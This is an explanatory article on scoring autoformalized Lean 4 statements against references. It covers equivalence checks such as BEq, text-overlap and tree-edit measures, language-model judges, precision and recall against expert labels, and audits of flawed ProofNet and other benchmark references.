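# Scoring autoformalized statements by proving them equivalent to a reference

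## Formal statements, references and kinds of equivalence

Statement autoformalization is the translation of a mathematical statement, without its proof, from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check. Large language models now do this for whole problem sets, textbooks and research papers, far more text than people can review line by line. Comparing two such systems, or filtering the output of one, therefore requires an automatic test of whether a translation is right. Some tests compare the system's translation (the candidate) with a reference, a formal version of the same statement that a person wrote or checked. The proof-based tests of this kind count a candidate as correct when a program can derive the candidate and the reference from each other.

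BEq and its successor BEq+ are two widely used tests of this kind. Both work in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant in which people state theorems and write proofs that a machine verifies.

### Reading a Lean statement

A standard exercise in algebra asks for a proof that every finite group with an even number of elements contains an element, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. (A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element and an inverse for each element.) Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, the paper that introduced BEq, illustrate their test with two Lean versions of this fact. With small changes of naming and order, one of them reads:

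```lean
theorem sP {G : Type*} [Fintype G] [Group G]
    (h : Fintype.card G % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ x : G, x ≠ 1 ∧ x = x⁻¹ := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem `sP` and introduces `G`, an arbitrary type, which here means a collection of objects. The curly brackets mean that Lean can infer `G` from context when someone uses the theorem. `[Group G]` gives `G` the structure of a group, and `[Fintype G]` makes it finite. The round brackets contain a hypothesis named `h`, which says that the number of elements of `G`, written `Fintype.card G`, leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. The colon after the hypothesis separates the theorem's assumptions from its claim. The claim is that there exists (`∃`) an `x` in `G` such that `x` is not the identity (`x ≠ 1`) and (`∧`) `x` equals its own inverse. The proof belongs after `:= by`, and `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof.

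`Group` and `Fintype` come from Mathlib, the main library of definitions and proved theorems for Lean 4, not from the core language. Liu and colleagues counted 243,797 objects in the copy they parsed, 139,933 of them theorems. A candidate can fail just by using a name that Mathlib lacks. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that invented a type called `IrratNum` for the irrational numbers.

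### What Lean checks

Lean rejects `IrratNum` at the typecheck. It translates a statement into a simpler core language (a step called elaboration) and reports an error if the translation fails. According to Poiroux and colleagues, a statement that passes has valid syntax, applies each operation to arguments of the right kind and makes valid use of the library. The typecheck is fast and always gives the same answer for the same statement. It needs no proof, because `sorry` can stand in for one.

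Proofs go through a further stage, because people and models seldom write a Lean proof out in full. They write tactics, commands that each build part of it. For example, the tactic `intro` turns the goal "if R then S" into the goal S with R as an assumption, and `exact?` searches the library for a result that finishes the goal. Lean assembles a proof term, the complete proof object, from the tactics. Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025) explain in *ProofBridge* that a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type. Verifying a proof therefore means checking that a term has the right type. A small program called the kernel does this and, according to Lean's language reference, does nothing else. Every proof has to pass the kernel, so a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* accordingly classes tactics as untrusted code.

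`sorry` is the exception. It relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything, so according to Lean's reference, it should not be used in finished proofs.

None of this machinery compares the formal statement with the sentence it came from. If `x ≠ 1 ∧` is deleted from the theorem above, the result still typechecks and has a very short proof, because the identity is its own inverse in every group. The kernel correctly accepts that proof, but the theorem is now trivial. Lean can't detect the mistake because the English sentence is never part of its input. Lean's reference documentation states that checking a finished proof is meaningful "if one believes the formal theorem statement corresponds to its intended informal meanings". Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SemantEq* that as automated provers improve, the main worry shifts from bad proofs to bad statements.

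### Measures with and without a reference

Some measures judge the candidate without a formal reference. These include the typecheck rate and side-by-side comparison of the English and the Lean by an expert or a language model. They are the only option for mathematics that nobody has formalized. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), for example, takes 227 statements from four university textbooks that contain no formal code, and requires each translation to compile, use `sorry` in place of the proof, and make the same mathematical claim as the source. Lean can check the first requirement, and a glance at the code is enough for the second. The third, faithfulness, is harder to establish, and a language model's judgment of it comes with no proof that anybody can check. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, add that such judges sometimes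 contradict themselves when asked twice about the same pair.

With a reference, both statements being compared are in Lean, so one can try to prove them equivalent there. But somebody has to supply the reference, and the check tests whether the candidate agrees with the reference, not with the English. A candidate that repeats a mistake in the reference passes, as Li and colleagues point out about their own method.

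Even with a perfect reference the comparison is hard, since one sentence has many correct formal versions. Here is the other version from Liu and colleagues, altered in the same small ways:

```lean
theorem sQ {G : Type*} [Fintype G] [Group G]
    (hEven : Even (card G)) :
    ∃ (x : G), x ≠ 1 ∧ x = x⁻¹ := by
  sorry
```

The hypothesis has a different name, `card` appears without its prefix, and `x : G` is in brackets. The only substantive difference is `Even`, which Mathlib defines as the existence of an r with n = r + r, whereas `sP` uses a remainder. Mathematicians would consider these the same theorem. Other pairs differ in the order of their hypotheses or the form of their conclusion.

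Yu and colleagues give a case where the form of the conclusion matters more than one would guess. "f is a constant function" can become any of these:

```lean
∀ x y, f x = f y          -- any two values agree
∃ c, ∀ x, f x = c         -- there is a common value
∃ c, f = fun _ => c       -- f is itself a constant function
```

Deriving the third line from the second requires function extensionality, the principle that functions that agree on every input are equal. Lean has it, but not every formal system does. The first line does not always imply the second. If f maps an empty set to an empty set, the first line holds because there are no values to compare, but the second fails because there is no c to serve as the common value. All three lines are reasonable translations, and the English sentence does not determine which one the reference should use.

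### Three kinds of sameness

The strictest comparison requires identical text. `sP` and `sQ` fail it, and would fail even if they differed only in the brackets around `x : G`.

Definitional equality is looser. Two expressions are definitionally equal when Lean can turn them into the same expression by computing and unfolding definitions, without using a theorem. These steps include renaming a bound variable, applying a function to its argument, replacing a defined name with its definition, and running a recursive definition on a concrete input. Statements are expressions too, so two statements can be definitionally equal.

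The usual example of the limits of definitional equality is addition of natural numbers. *Equality*, a set of course notes from Imperial College London, works through it. Lean defines x + y by recursion on y, with two clauses: x + 0 is x, and x + (y + 1) is (x + y) + 1. So n + 0 reduces to n by the first clause. But 0 + n does not reduce, because n is a variable and neither clause applies until it is replaced by zero or a successor. The equation 0 + n = n is still true, but proving it takes induction. For n = 0 it holds by the first clause, and if 0 + n = n then 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1. If Lean defined addition by recursion on x instead, 0 + n would reduce to n, and n + 0 = n would need the induction. For real numbers, which Lean builds in a more complicated way, neither r + 0 nor 0 + r is definitionally equal to r.

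A relation that depends on such details is a poor test of translations. It separates x + y = z from y + x = z, as Li and colleagues note, and it separates `sP` from `sQ`, because a remainder does not unfold into a sum r + r. It can also be too permissive. It identifies 1 + 1 = 2 with 2 = 2, and a reader could fairly object that translating the first as the second loses the content.

Provable equivalence drops the restriction to computation. Two statements are equivalent when each can be proved from the other, using the whole library. This covers commutativity, the induction above and the two spellings of evenness. Unfortunately, it also makes any two proved statements equivalent, because the proof of each implication can ignore its assumption. For example, "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" are equivalent in Lean because Mathlib proves both. Yu and colleagues give 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's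 Last Theorem as another such pair, now that Lean has a proof of the latter.

The group theorem illustrates the problem. Suppose the reference is `sP` and the candidate is the same theorem without `x ≠ 1`. The reference implies the candidate, since the candidate only drops half of the conclusion. The candidate does not help prove the reference, but Mathlib contains Cauchy's theorem, by which a finite group whose order is divisible by a prime p has an element of order p. With p = 2, this proves the reference without using the candidate, so the two statements are provably equivalent and the empty candidate passes. Benchmark exercises mostly ask for proofs of true statements, so under this criterion a strong enough prover would accept almost any true candidate.

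### The two-way check

Tests for identical text or definitional equality reject some good translations, while tests for provable equivalence accept some bad ones. BEq and its successors are meant to be looser than definitional equality but stricter than provable equivalence. Liu and colleagues observe that people recognize two statements as the same when they can see it quickly, and conclude that a test should look for short proofs that use limited means.

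The resulting metric has a general form. Write R for the reference, C for the candidate, and R ⊢ᵨ C for "a prover under the restriction ρ finds a proof of C with R as an assumption". Then

C counts as correct if and only if R ⊢ᵨ C and C ⊢ᵨ R.

If ρ allows only computation and unfolding, equivalence under ρ is definitional equality. If ρ allows every step and the prover is perfect, it is provable equivalence. The methods fall between these extremes. BEq lets a language model use eleven tactics, BEq+ runs fixed proof scripts, and newer methods examine the finished proof or compare the statements part by part.

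In practice the check starts from two statements that both typecheck. A program writes a Lean file in which one of them, the antecedent, appears as a theorem closed with `sorry`, and the other appears below it as the goal. It may look odd to build on a theorem without a proof, but Lean consults only the statement when it applies a theorem and never looks at the proof, as Kyle Miller explained to a puzzled user in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of the Lean community's discussions. The program must make sure that this is the only `sorry` in the file, since a second one would prove the goal by itself. Then the prover goes to work. For the group theorem, with `sQ` as the antecedent and `sP` as the goal, Liu and colleagues show this proof:

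```lean
  have hG : Even (card G) := by exact?
  exact sQ hG
```

The first line uses `exact?` to find the library lemma that derives evenness from a remainder of 0, and the second applies `sQ` to the result. The program then swaps the two statements and runs again. It accepts the pair only if both runs succeed.

A successful search for an equivalence proof produces one that Lean has checked, but a search that runs out of time or permitted steps does not show that the statements differ. Yu and colleagues criticize BEq+ for reporting "not equivalent" in such cases. When their own program finds no equivalence proof, it reports "inconclusive" unless it can prove that the statements differ.

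### Precision and recall

To find out how far such a test can be trusted, researchers run it on pairs that people have already labelled. A false acceptance is a verdict of "equivalent" on a pair that people judge not equivalent, and a false rejection is the opposite mistake. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are truly equivalent:

precision = correct acceptances / (correct acceptances + false acceptances).

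Recall is the share of truly equivalent pairs that the test accepts:

recall = correct acceptances / (correct acceptances + false rejections).

Liu and colleagues had experts label 200 pairs, each with a candidate statement and a reference. Two autoformalizers produced 100 candidates each, and the references came from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises. The experts found 70 pairs equivalent and 130 not. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

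| Measure | Correct acceptances | False acceptances | False rejections | Correct rejections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 0 | 0 | 70 | 130 | undefined | 0% |
| Definitional equality | 8 | 0 | 62 | 130 | 100% | 11.4% |
| Typecheck | 70 | 130 | 0 | 0 | 35% | 100% |

None of the 70 good translations matched its reference character for character, even with spaces ignored. Definitional equality has perfect precision here, but it accepted only eight candidates. The typecheck row has extreme values because Liu and colleagues sampled only candidates that had already passed the typecheck.

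Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor summary of such a table. Requiring identical text reaches 65% by rejecting everything, because 130 of the 200 pairs should be rejected, and definitional equality does barely better at 69%. Wrong rejections also lower a system's published score, while wrong acceptances raise it. If a single system had produced all 200 candidates, it would score 35% by the experts' labels, 4% by definitional equality and 100% by the typecheck.

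## What typecheck rates and similarity scores measure, and where they mislead

A search for equivalence proofs has to run separately for every pair of statements. Many papers report cheaper measures instead, and the cheapest is the typecheck rate:

typecheck rate = candidates that pass Lean's typecheck / candidates produced.

Poiroux and colleagues found typecheck rates between 4% and 57.2% in earlier work, depending on the method and the benchmark. The rate also depends on the number of attempts, because some papers let a system try each problem several times and count the problem if any attempt passes. RAutoformalizer, which Liu and colleagues built alongside BEq, looks up relevant Mathlib definitions before it translates. Its typecheck rate on ProofNet is 57.22% with one attempt and 77.27% with eight.

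Typechecking doesn't test whether a formal statement has the right meaning, but typecheck rates could still be used to rank systems if roughly the same share of each system's output that typechecks were correct.

Results for 2024 models contradict that assumption. Liu and colleagues ran several systems on Con-NF, a set of 961 theorems from a research-level Lean project in set theory, with one attempt per theorem. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

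| System | Typecheck | Pass BEq | Passing share of well-formed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean Workbook model | 270 (28.10%) | 9 (0.94%) | 3% |
| RAutoformalizer | 197 (20.50%) | 110 (11.45%) | 56% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 94 (9.78%) | 14 (1.46%) | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, prompted | 90 (9.37%) | 27 (2.81%) | 30% |

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Lean Workbook model on Lean Workbook, a collection of about 57,000 pairs of English and Lean statements. The model ranks first in the typecheck column and last in the BEq column. DeepSeek-V2.5 was given only a prompt with three worked examples, and its statements typecheck a third as often and pass BEq three times as often. This is plausibly because Con-NF depends on definitions outside Mathlib, and a model can produce valid Lean by writing about familiar objects instead.

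BEq rejects some good translations, so the true count may be higher than nine. Experts who checked 278 outputs from three versions of RAutoformalizer on Con-NF found four false rejections by BEq and no false acceptances. Errors at about that rate would narrow the gap between the two models but not close it.

### Text overlap

BLEU compares the candidate with a reference. Papineni and colleagues devised it in 2002 to score machine translation between human languages. It counts the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens, that the candidate shares with the reference. The usual version uses runs of one to four tokens:

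BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with a repeated n-gram counted at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate.

Take the sentence "if x and y are real numbers and x < y, then x³ < y³", with this reference and two invented candidates:

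```lean
theorem t (x y : ℝ) (h : x < y) : x ^ 3 < y ^ 3      -- reference
theorem t (x y : ℝ) (h : x < y) : x ^ 3 > y ^ 3      -- reversed
theorem t (a b : ℝ) (hab : a < b) : a ^ 3 < b ^ 3    -- renamed
```

The reversed candidate is false, as x = 0 and y = 1 show. The renamed one is definitionally equal to the reference. If we leave out `theorem t`, which all three share, and count every name, number and symbol as one token, each statement has 21 tokens, so BP is 1.

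| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed (wrong) | 20/21 | 18/20 | 16/19 | 14/18 | 0.87 |
| Renamed (right) | 14/21 | 7/20 | 3/19 | 1/18 | 0.21 |

Changing one token near the end changes only the few runs that contain it. The new variable names appear throughout the statement, so the only four-token run left unchanged is `: ℝ ) (`, which has no mathematical content.

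A more idiomatic translation scores even lower. `theorem t : StrictMono (fun x : ℝ => x ^ 3)` uses Mathlib's term for a strictly increasing function and unfolds to the reference. It shares no run of four tokens with the reference, so p₄ and the whole product are 0. Many implementations replace such zeros with small numbers, so the score ends up slightly above zero. Any threshold low enough to accept either good translation also accepts the false one.

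Poiroux and colleagues report that Azerbayev and colleagues, who created ProofNet in 2023, found a low correlation between BLEU scores and translation accuracy.

### The 200 labelled pairs

A set of 200 expert-labelled ProofNet pairs allows a direct test. Liu and colleagues translated the whole benchmark with both OpenAI's o1-preview and an early version of RAutoformalizer, which was given the correct list of definitions for each problem. They then removed duplicates among the well-formed translations and drew the 200 pairs at random. Four experts, one from formal verification and three from computer science, labelled the pairs separately and then met to settle their disagreements.

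The comparison includes two language models as judges, DeepSeek-V2.5 and InternLM2-Math-Plus-20B, a smaller model for mathematics. Each judge first puts each Lean statement into one line of English. It then receives the two lines and decides whether they pose the same problem. Each judge runs sixteen times per pair, and the majority verdict counts.

The table below adds BLEU, the two votes and BEq to the three measures already compared on these pairs.

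| Measure | Correct acceptances | False acceptances | False rejections | Correct rejections | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 0 | 0 | 70 | 130 | undefined | 0% | 65.0% |
| Typecheck | 70 | 130 | 0 | 0 | 35.00% | 100% | 35.0% |
| BLEU, best threshold | 17 | 10 | 53 | 120 | 62.96% | 24.29% | 68.5% |
| InternLM2 vote | 66 | 99 | 4 | 31 | 40.00% | 94.29% | 48.5% |
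| DeepSeek-V2.5 vote | 60 | 25 | 10 | 105 | 70.59% | 85.71% | 82.5% |
| Definitional equality | 8 | 0 | 62 | 130 | 100% | 11.43% | 69.0% |
| BEq | 51 | 0 | 19 | 130 | 100% | 72.86% | 90.5% |

Liu and colleagues also list E3, an equivalence checker that works only for Euclidean geometry, and so give no figures for it.

BLEU gets 137 verdicts right, seven more than a program that rejects everything. Even that margin overstates BLEU's accuracy, because Liu and colleagues tried every possible threshold on these same pairs and kept the best result. Someone scoring a new system has no labels for choosing a threshold.

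The DeepSeek vote and BEq are the only serious options. The vote errs mainly by accepting bad translations, and BEq by rejecting good ones. The vote accepts nine more good translations than BEq, but also 25 more bad ones. Over all 200 candidates, the vote would give a score of 42.5% and BEq 25.5%, while the experts labeled 35% as good.

The InternLM2 row is the most instructive, because BEq uses the same model to write proofs. As a judge it let through 99 bad translations. As a prover it let through none, since Lean checks whatever it writes. (A library search finds most of BEq's proofs before the model has to try.)

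The 100% precision is based on 51 acceptances. With no errors in 51 trials, the true error rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. Evaluations on larger samples have since found a few false acceptances by BEq.

### Measures that compare structure

Those larger samples come from a group of mathematicians at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who wanted a measure between text overlap and proof. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)*, first have Lean's language server write both statements in a uniform style, with every type made explicit. A program then turns each statement into an operator tree, in which an operator sits above the things it applies to. For x ^ 3 < y ^ 3, the tree has `<` at the top, two `^` nodes below it, and x, 3, y and 3 at the bottom, seven nodes in all. The tree edit distance d is the smallest number of steps that turn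 one tree into the other, where a step inserts, deletes or relabels a node. The similarity of trees T₁ and T₂ is

similarity = 1 − d(T₁, T₂) / max(|T₁|, |T₂|),

where |T| is the number of nodes. GTED generalizes the distance by allowing further kinds of step with costs of their own. The version they tested adds one, the renaming of variables.

Renaming removes BLEU's worst fault in the example above. Plain tree edit distance counts both new names in the conclusion as edits and gives the renamed candidate 5/7, or 0.71, while a measure that doesn't count renaming as an edit gives it 1. The reversed inequality makes the theorem false, but its conclusion still scores 6/7, or 0.86, because it differs from the reference in only one of seven nodes. y + x needs two edits to become x + y and scores only 1/3, a weakness that the GTED paper acknowledges.

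The same group's next measure, TransTED, adds some proof search to the comparison. *ASSESS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts an equals sign between the two statements and uses Lean to transform the equation. Each step replaces the equation with one that implies it, as x = y implies f(x) = f(y), and the program searches for steps that bring the two sides closer together. If Lean proves the equation, the distance is 0. If the search runs out of time, the program returns the smallest distance it has found. In one example, both statements express that a nonzero rational times an irrational is irrational, but with the hypotheses and factors in different orders. Their plain tree similarity is 0.24, but TransTED finds a proof and gives them a similarity of 1.

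These measures give partial credit. BEq rejects a translation with one wrong index just as it rejects complete nonsense, but someone who plans to repair the output by hand would like to see the near misses first. *ASSESS* recommends TransTED for that purpose, and when TransTED wrongly accepts a pair, its search can end at the exact spot where the two statements differ.

The size of the score is a poor guide to correctness, though. *ASSESS* includes an equivalent pair about the sum 2010 + 2011 + ⋯ + 4018 that scores 0.17, because one version gives the sum a name in a hypothesis and the other writes it directly into the conclusion. A pair that is not equivalent scores 0.81. It formalizes the inequality

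(Σ aⱼbⱼ)² ≤ (Σ j·aⱼ²)(Σ bⱼ²/j), with j running from 1 to n.

The reference numbers the terms from 0, and the candidate writes j + 1 where the reference writes j. The candidate is the faithful translation. In the reference, the first term of one sum is multiplied by 0 and the first term of the other is divided by 0, which Lean also evaluates to 0. So for n = 1 the right side is 0, and the reference is false.

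Both papers tested their measures against expert labels. For GTED, four experts labelled the output of one translation model. For *ASSESS*, seven experts labelled 1,247 pairs, with candidates from four models. The problems come from ProofNet and from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. All the candidates typecheck, so using the typecheck as the measure means accepting everything. The table gives each measure's accuracy.

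| Labelled pairs | Accept everything | BLEU | Model vote | BEq | Tree measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTED, miniF2F (205) | 59.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 70.7% |
| GTED, ProofNet (93) | 52.7% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 55.9% | 69.9% |
| ASSESS, miniF2F (831) | 73.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% | 59.4% | 70.2% |
| ASSESS, ProofNet (416) | 58.7% | 57.2% | 54.6% | 60.3% | 67.3% |

GTED, the tree measure, has the best accuracy of the four working methods in three rows and ties with BLEU in the other. Some margins are small, such as its five-pair lead over BLEU on miniF2F. In the third row, accepting every candidate would be more accurate than any of the methods, because 614 of the 831 candidates are correct.

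For this reason both papers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement with the experts and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the measure accepted the same number of pairs at random. Accepting everything has a kappa of 0. On miniF2F, GTED agrees with the experts on 70.7% of pairs where chance would give 47.9%, so its kappa is 0.44, against 0.41 for BEq. TransTED reaches 0.35 on miniF2F and 0.30 on ProofNet, and BEq 0.29 and 0.28. These are modest advantages, and they depend on thresholds that the researchers chose on the same pairs they scored. The best threshold for TransTED was 0.61 on miniF2F and 0.38 on ProofNet, so a value from one benchmark does not carry over to another.

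TransTED and BEq differ far more in the kinds of error they make than in their total errors. Over all 1,247 pairs, TransTED accepted 150 bad translations and BEq accepted five, but BEq missed 497 of the 858 good ones, more than twice as many as TransTED. On the smaller ProofNet sample in the GTED paper, BEq accepted only eight of 49 good translations. Its recall therefore varies between tests, and was 72.86% in Liu and colleagues' original one.

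TransTED is also slow. It took an average of 51 seconds per pair on miniF2F and 131 seconds on ProofNet, though it needs no graphics card. BEq took 31 and 36 seconds using a graphics card. Plain tree similarity took just over a second.

### Newer models and harder problems

All of these comparisons start from candidates that already typecheck, and most use models that are now out of date. In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) also examined candidates that fail to typecheck. They had DeepSeek V4-Pro translate 186 problems from a corrected version of ProofNet, then recorded whether each candidate typechecked in Lean and whether Claude Opus 4.7 judged it equivalent to the reference. If a candidate did not typecheck, Claude judged whether it would be equivalent once its Lean errors were fixed.

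| | Judged equivalent | Judged not equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Typechecks | 95 | 16 |
| Fails the typecheck | 61 | 14 |

The typecheck rate is 59.7%. The judge, which is a model, considered 86% of the 111 candidates that pass equivalent to the reference. In Liu and colleagues' sample, human experts accepted 35% of the typechecked candidates. The different judges mean the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. For a strong model on undergraduate exercises, the typecheck rate has become a fair approximation of the share of good translations.

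The largest group of failures, 61 candidates, had the right mathematics but invalid Lean, so a low typecheck rate can come from unfamiliarity with Mathlib rather than from misreading the problem. When the model received Lean's error messages and up to three more tries, 141 candidates passed the typecheck and the judge accepted 131 of them. The number of well-formed but wrong candidates fell only from 16 to 10. Fourteen of the original 16 became correct, but eight other problems ended up with a well-formed but wrong translation, including three that had been translated correctly before the retries.

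Such repairs distort similarity scores. On first attempts, GTED and the model judge gave success rates about 7 percentage points apart. On the output of three methods that use Lean's typecheck to repair or select candidates, the gap was 26 to 37 points. Taking the judge's verdicts as the standard, Dai and colleagues traced 30% to 56% of GTED's false rejections to rewriting forced by Lean's errors. A system can therefore improve by one measure while its tree-edit score barely rises.

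On harder mathematics, there is still a gap between how many formalizations compile and how many pass an equivalence test. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 178 problems at postgraduate and research level. Systems must supply a proof along with each statement, so the compile rate is stricter than a typecheck rate. Claude Code, using Opus 4.8 and a set of Lean search tools, produced 110 solutions that compile (61.8%). Only 20 of them, or 11.2% of the benchmark, also had a statement that passed the benchmark's equivalence test.

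That test, SA-Pass, replaces the reference with a list of simpler theorems that are together equivalent to it. The candidate must imply each theorem on the list, and the whole list must imply the candidate. This allows partial credit based on proofs. A softer version of the score gives half the marks for the share of listed theorems that the candidate implies, and half if the list implies the candidate. The best system gets 18.3% on it. By definition, even a trivial theorem earns at least half marks on this version, because everything implies it.

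Han and colleagues also compared the measures with expert judgments on the output of six systems. SA-Pass agreed with the experts on 98.8% of outputs, BEq+ on 80.6% and the compile rate on 17.8%. If the experts rejected every output that did not compile, then at most 17.8% of the outputs were equivalent to the intended theorem, and a program that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts at least 82.2% of the time. That is more often than BEq+ did, so the 80.6% figure is not evidence that BEq+ can identify good translations of research-level theorems.

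### Model judges and equivalence proofs

Unlike a prover, a model judge can work without a reference. It can also assess a candidate that does not typecheck, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment, and identify which of two statements is at fault. After the retries in that experiment, two problems still had their original well-formed but "wrong" translations, and in both the judge traced the mismatch to the reference. One exercise asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ + 1/n is not an integer, but its reference adds up copies of 1/(n + 2) instead. An equivalence check correctly fails on such a pair, but the failure does not indicate that the candidate was right.

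The weakness of LLM judges is that their standards vary between models, which makes their scores hard to compare. Three of the studies above used the same voting scheme on ProofNet pairs with successive DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V2.5 accepted 86% of the good translations, V3 accepted 57% and V3.2-Exp accepted 45%, though part of the change must come from differences in the candidates between studies. Judging can also be expensive. Han and colleagues spent about $480 to have three commercial models judge each output three times. Current models are probably better judges than any of these DeepSeek versions.

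An equivalence proof, which Lean can check, does not depend on how plausible a statement looks. Liu and colleagues give the example "show that sin(π/12) is an algebraic number", meaning a root of a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. One formalization contains `Real.sin (Real.pi/12)` and the other `sin (pi/12)`. They look alike, and a model translating them into English would very likely produce the same sentence for both. But Lean treated `pi` in the second version as a variable, so that version makes the false claim that sin(x/12) is algebraic for every real number x. The correct version follows from this claim by setting x = π, but the claim can't be proved from the correct version, so BEq rejects the pair.

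A prover is more reliable when it accepts a pair than when it rejects one, so judges are most useful on the pairs it rejects. In Liu and colleagues' sample, BEq rejects 149 pairs, of which 19 are good translations.

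## Preparing the references and labelled pairs

Every comparison with a reference assumes that the reference faithfully translates the English. If the reference contains a mistake, the check passes a candidate that repeats it and fails a correct one.

Exercise 3.8 in Axler's linear algebra textbook is an example. It takes a linear map T from a finite-dimensional vector space V to a space W. It asks for a subspace U of V that meets the null space of T only in 0 and whose image under T is the whole range of T. Here is ProofNet's reference, in Lean 4 spelling, with a corrected version below it:

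```lean
-- ProofNet's reference
theorem ref {F V W : Type*} [Field F]
    [AddCommGroup V] [Module F V] [AddCommGroup W] [Module F W]
    (L : V →ₗ[F] W) :
    ∃ U : Submodule F V, U ⊓ LinearMap.ker L = ⊥ ∧
      LinearMap.range L = LinearMap.range (L.domRestrict U) := sorry

-- corrected
theorem fixed {F V W : Type*} [Field F]
    [AddCommGroup V] [Module F V] [AddCommGroup W] [Module F W]
    [FiniteDimensional F V] (L : V →ₗ[F] W) :
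    ∃ U : Submodule F V, U ⊓ LinearMap.ker L = ⊥ ∧
      LinearMap.range L = LinearMap.range (L.domRestrict U) := sorry
```

`L` is the linear map, `⊓` is intersection, `⊥` is the zero subspace, and `domRestrict` limits `L` to `U`. The only difference is `[FiniteDimensional F V]`, which the reference leaves out. The theorem is true without this hypothesis because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, so the reference is more general than the exercise. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) incorrectly presents finite-dimensionality as a missing hypothesis that the theorem needs.

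The omission still affects which candidates pass. A candidate that includes the hypothesis, as the exercise does, follows immediately from the reference. But to derive the reference from that candidate, the prover would have to show that an arbitrary V is finite-dimensional, which is false. The prover could only prove the reference directly from Mathlib, and the checks try to exclude such proofs. So the faithful candidate fails, while one that omits the hypothesis passes.

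Other references are vacuously true. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, was meant to define N as the smallest period of W, so it required that no smaller number be a period. But 0 is smaller than N and is always a period under the formal definition, so the hypotheses contradicted each other and the theorem held regardless of its conclusion. Every candidate implies such a reference, but a correct candidate doesn't follow from it.

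The effect on a score is easy to estimate. Let e be the share of references that are wrong, a the system's true accuracy, and m the share of the wrong references whose mistake the system repeats. If the check itself makes no errors, and the system is equally accurate on all entries, then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m.

If e = 31.8%, the figure from an audit of ProofNet, a perfect system scores 68.2%. Two hypothetical systems with accuracies of 80% and 60% would score 57.7% and 47.3% if the better one repeated the reference's mistake on 10% of the bad entries and the weaker one on 20%. The gap between them would shrink from 20 points to about 10. A weaker system that repeated enough of the references' mistakes could even score higher than the better one. In *ProofNet fix*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Poiroux (2024) gave this as a reason to repair the benchmark, since bad references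 favour models that make the same mistakes as people.

### Audits of ProofNet and other benchmarks

ProofNet's 371 references were originally written in Lean 3. Poiroux and colleagues found that two Lean 4 ports were direct translations with minimal changes. Many of the ports' mistakes came from the Lean 3 versions. Poiroux estimated in the chat thread that more than 25% of the pairs were inaccurate. The finished audit found mistakes in 118 entries, or 31.8%.

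In each of three passes over the whole benchmark, the auditors first read every statement. They then ran the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on the statements and read the proofs it found, because a suspiciously easy proof often relies on a flaw that a reader missed. Finally, they used a program to search for counterexamples and for hypotheses that contradict each other.

Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2025) published the corrected set, ProofNet#, with two other datasets in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*. ProofNet# changes only the references, not the English, so typecheck rates and human evaluations on the old set are still comparable with new ones, but scores from BEq or any other reference-based measure are not.

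ProofNet# also contains errors. Poiroux warned in the thread that he was not a Lean expert and might have overlooked some mistakes or introduced new ones. The reference that adds up copies of 1/(n + 2), which Dai and colleagues' experiment revealed, was in a corrected version of ProofNet.

Later audits suggest that such defects are still common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that scan Lean statements for known hazards and ran them on 13 released variants of five benchmarks. The most serious findings are statements with a counterexample, statements with contradictory hypotheses, and files that assume results as axioms. Most of the other findings involve arithmetic. Lean gives every expression a value, so 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. For each division, the programs try to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor is not zero, and they report the statement if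 the proof attempt fails.

The programs reported 4,833 findings in about 10,000 problems, and 398 of these findings came with a machine-checkable certificate that something is wrong. Neither number is an error rate, because most findings are warnings, the 13 variants include several copies of the same benchmark, and half of the certified findings are axioms in ProverBench. The programs certified five defects in the original ProofNet and one in ProofNet#. People found 118 bad entries in the Lean 4 ports, so programs of this kind evidently miss most mistakes.

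Language models catch more errors but also raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. That is good enough to shortlist problems for a human reviewer.

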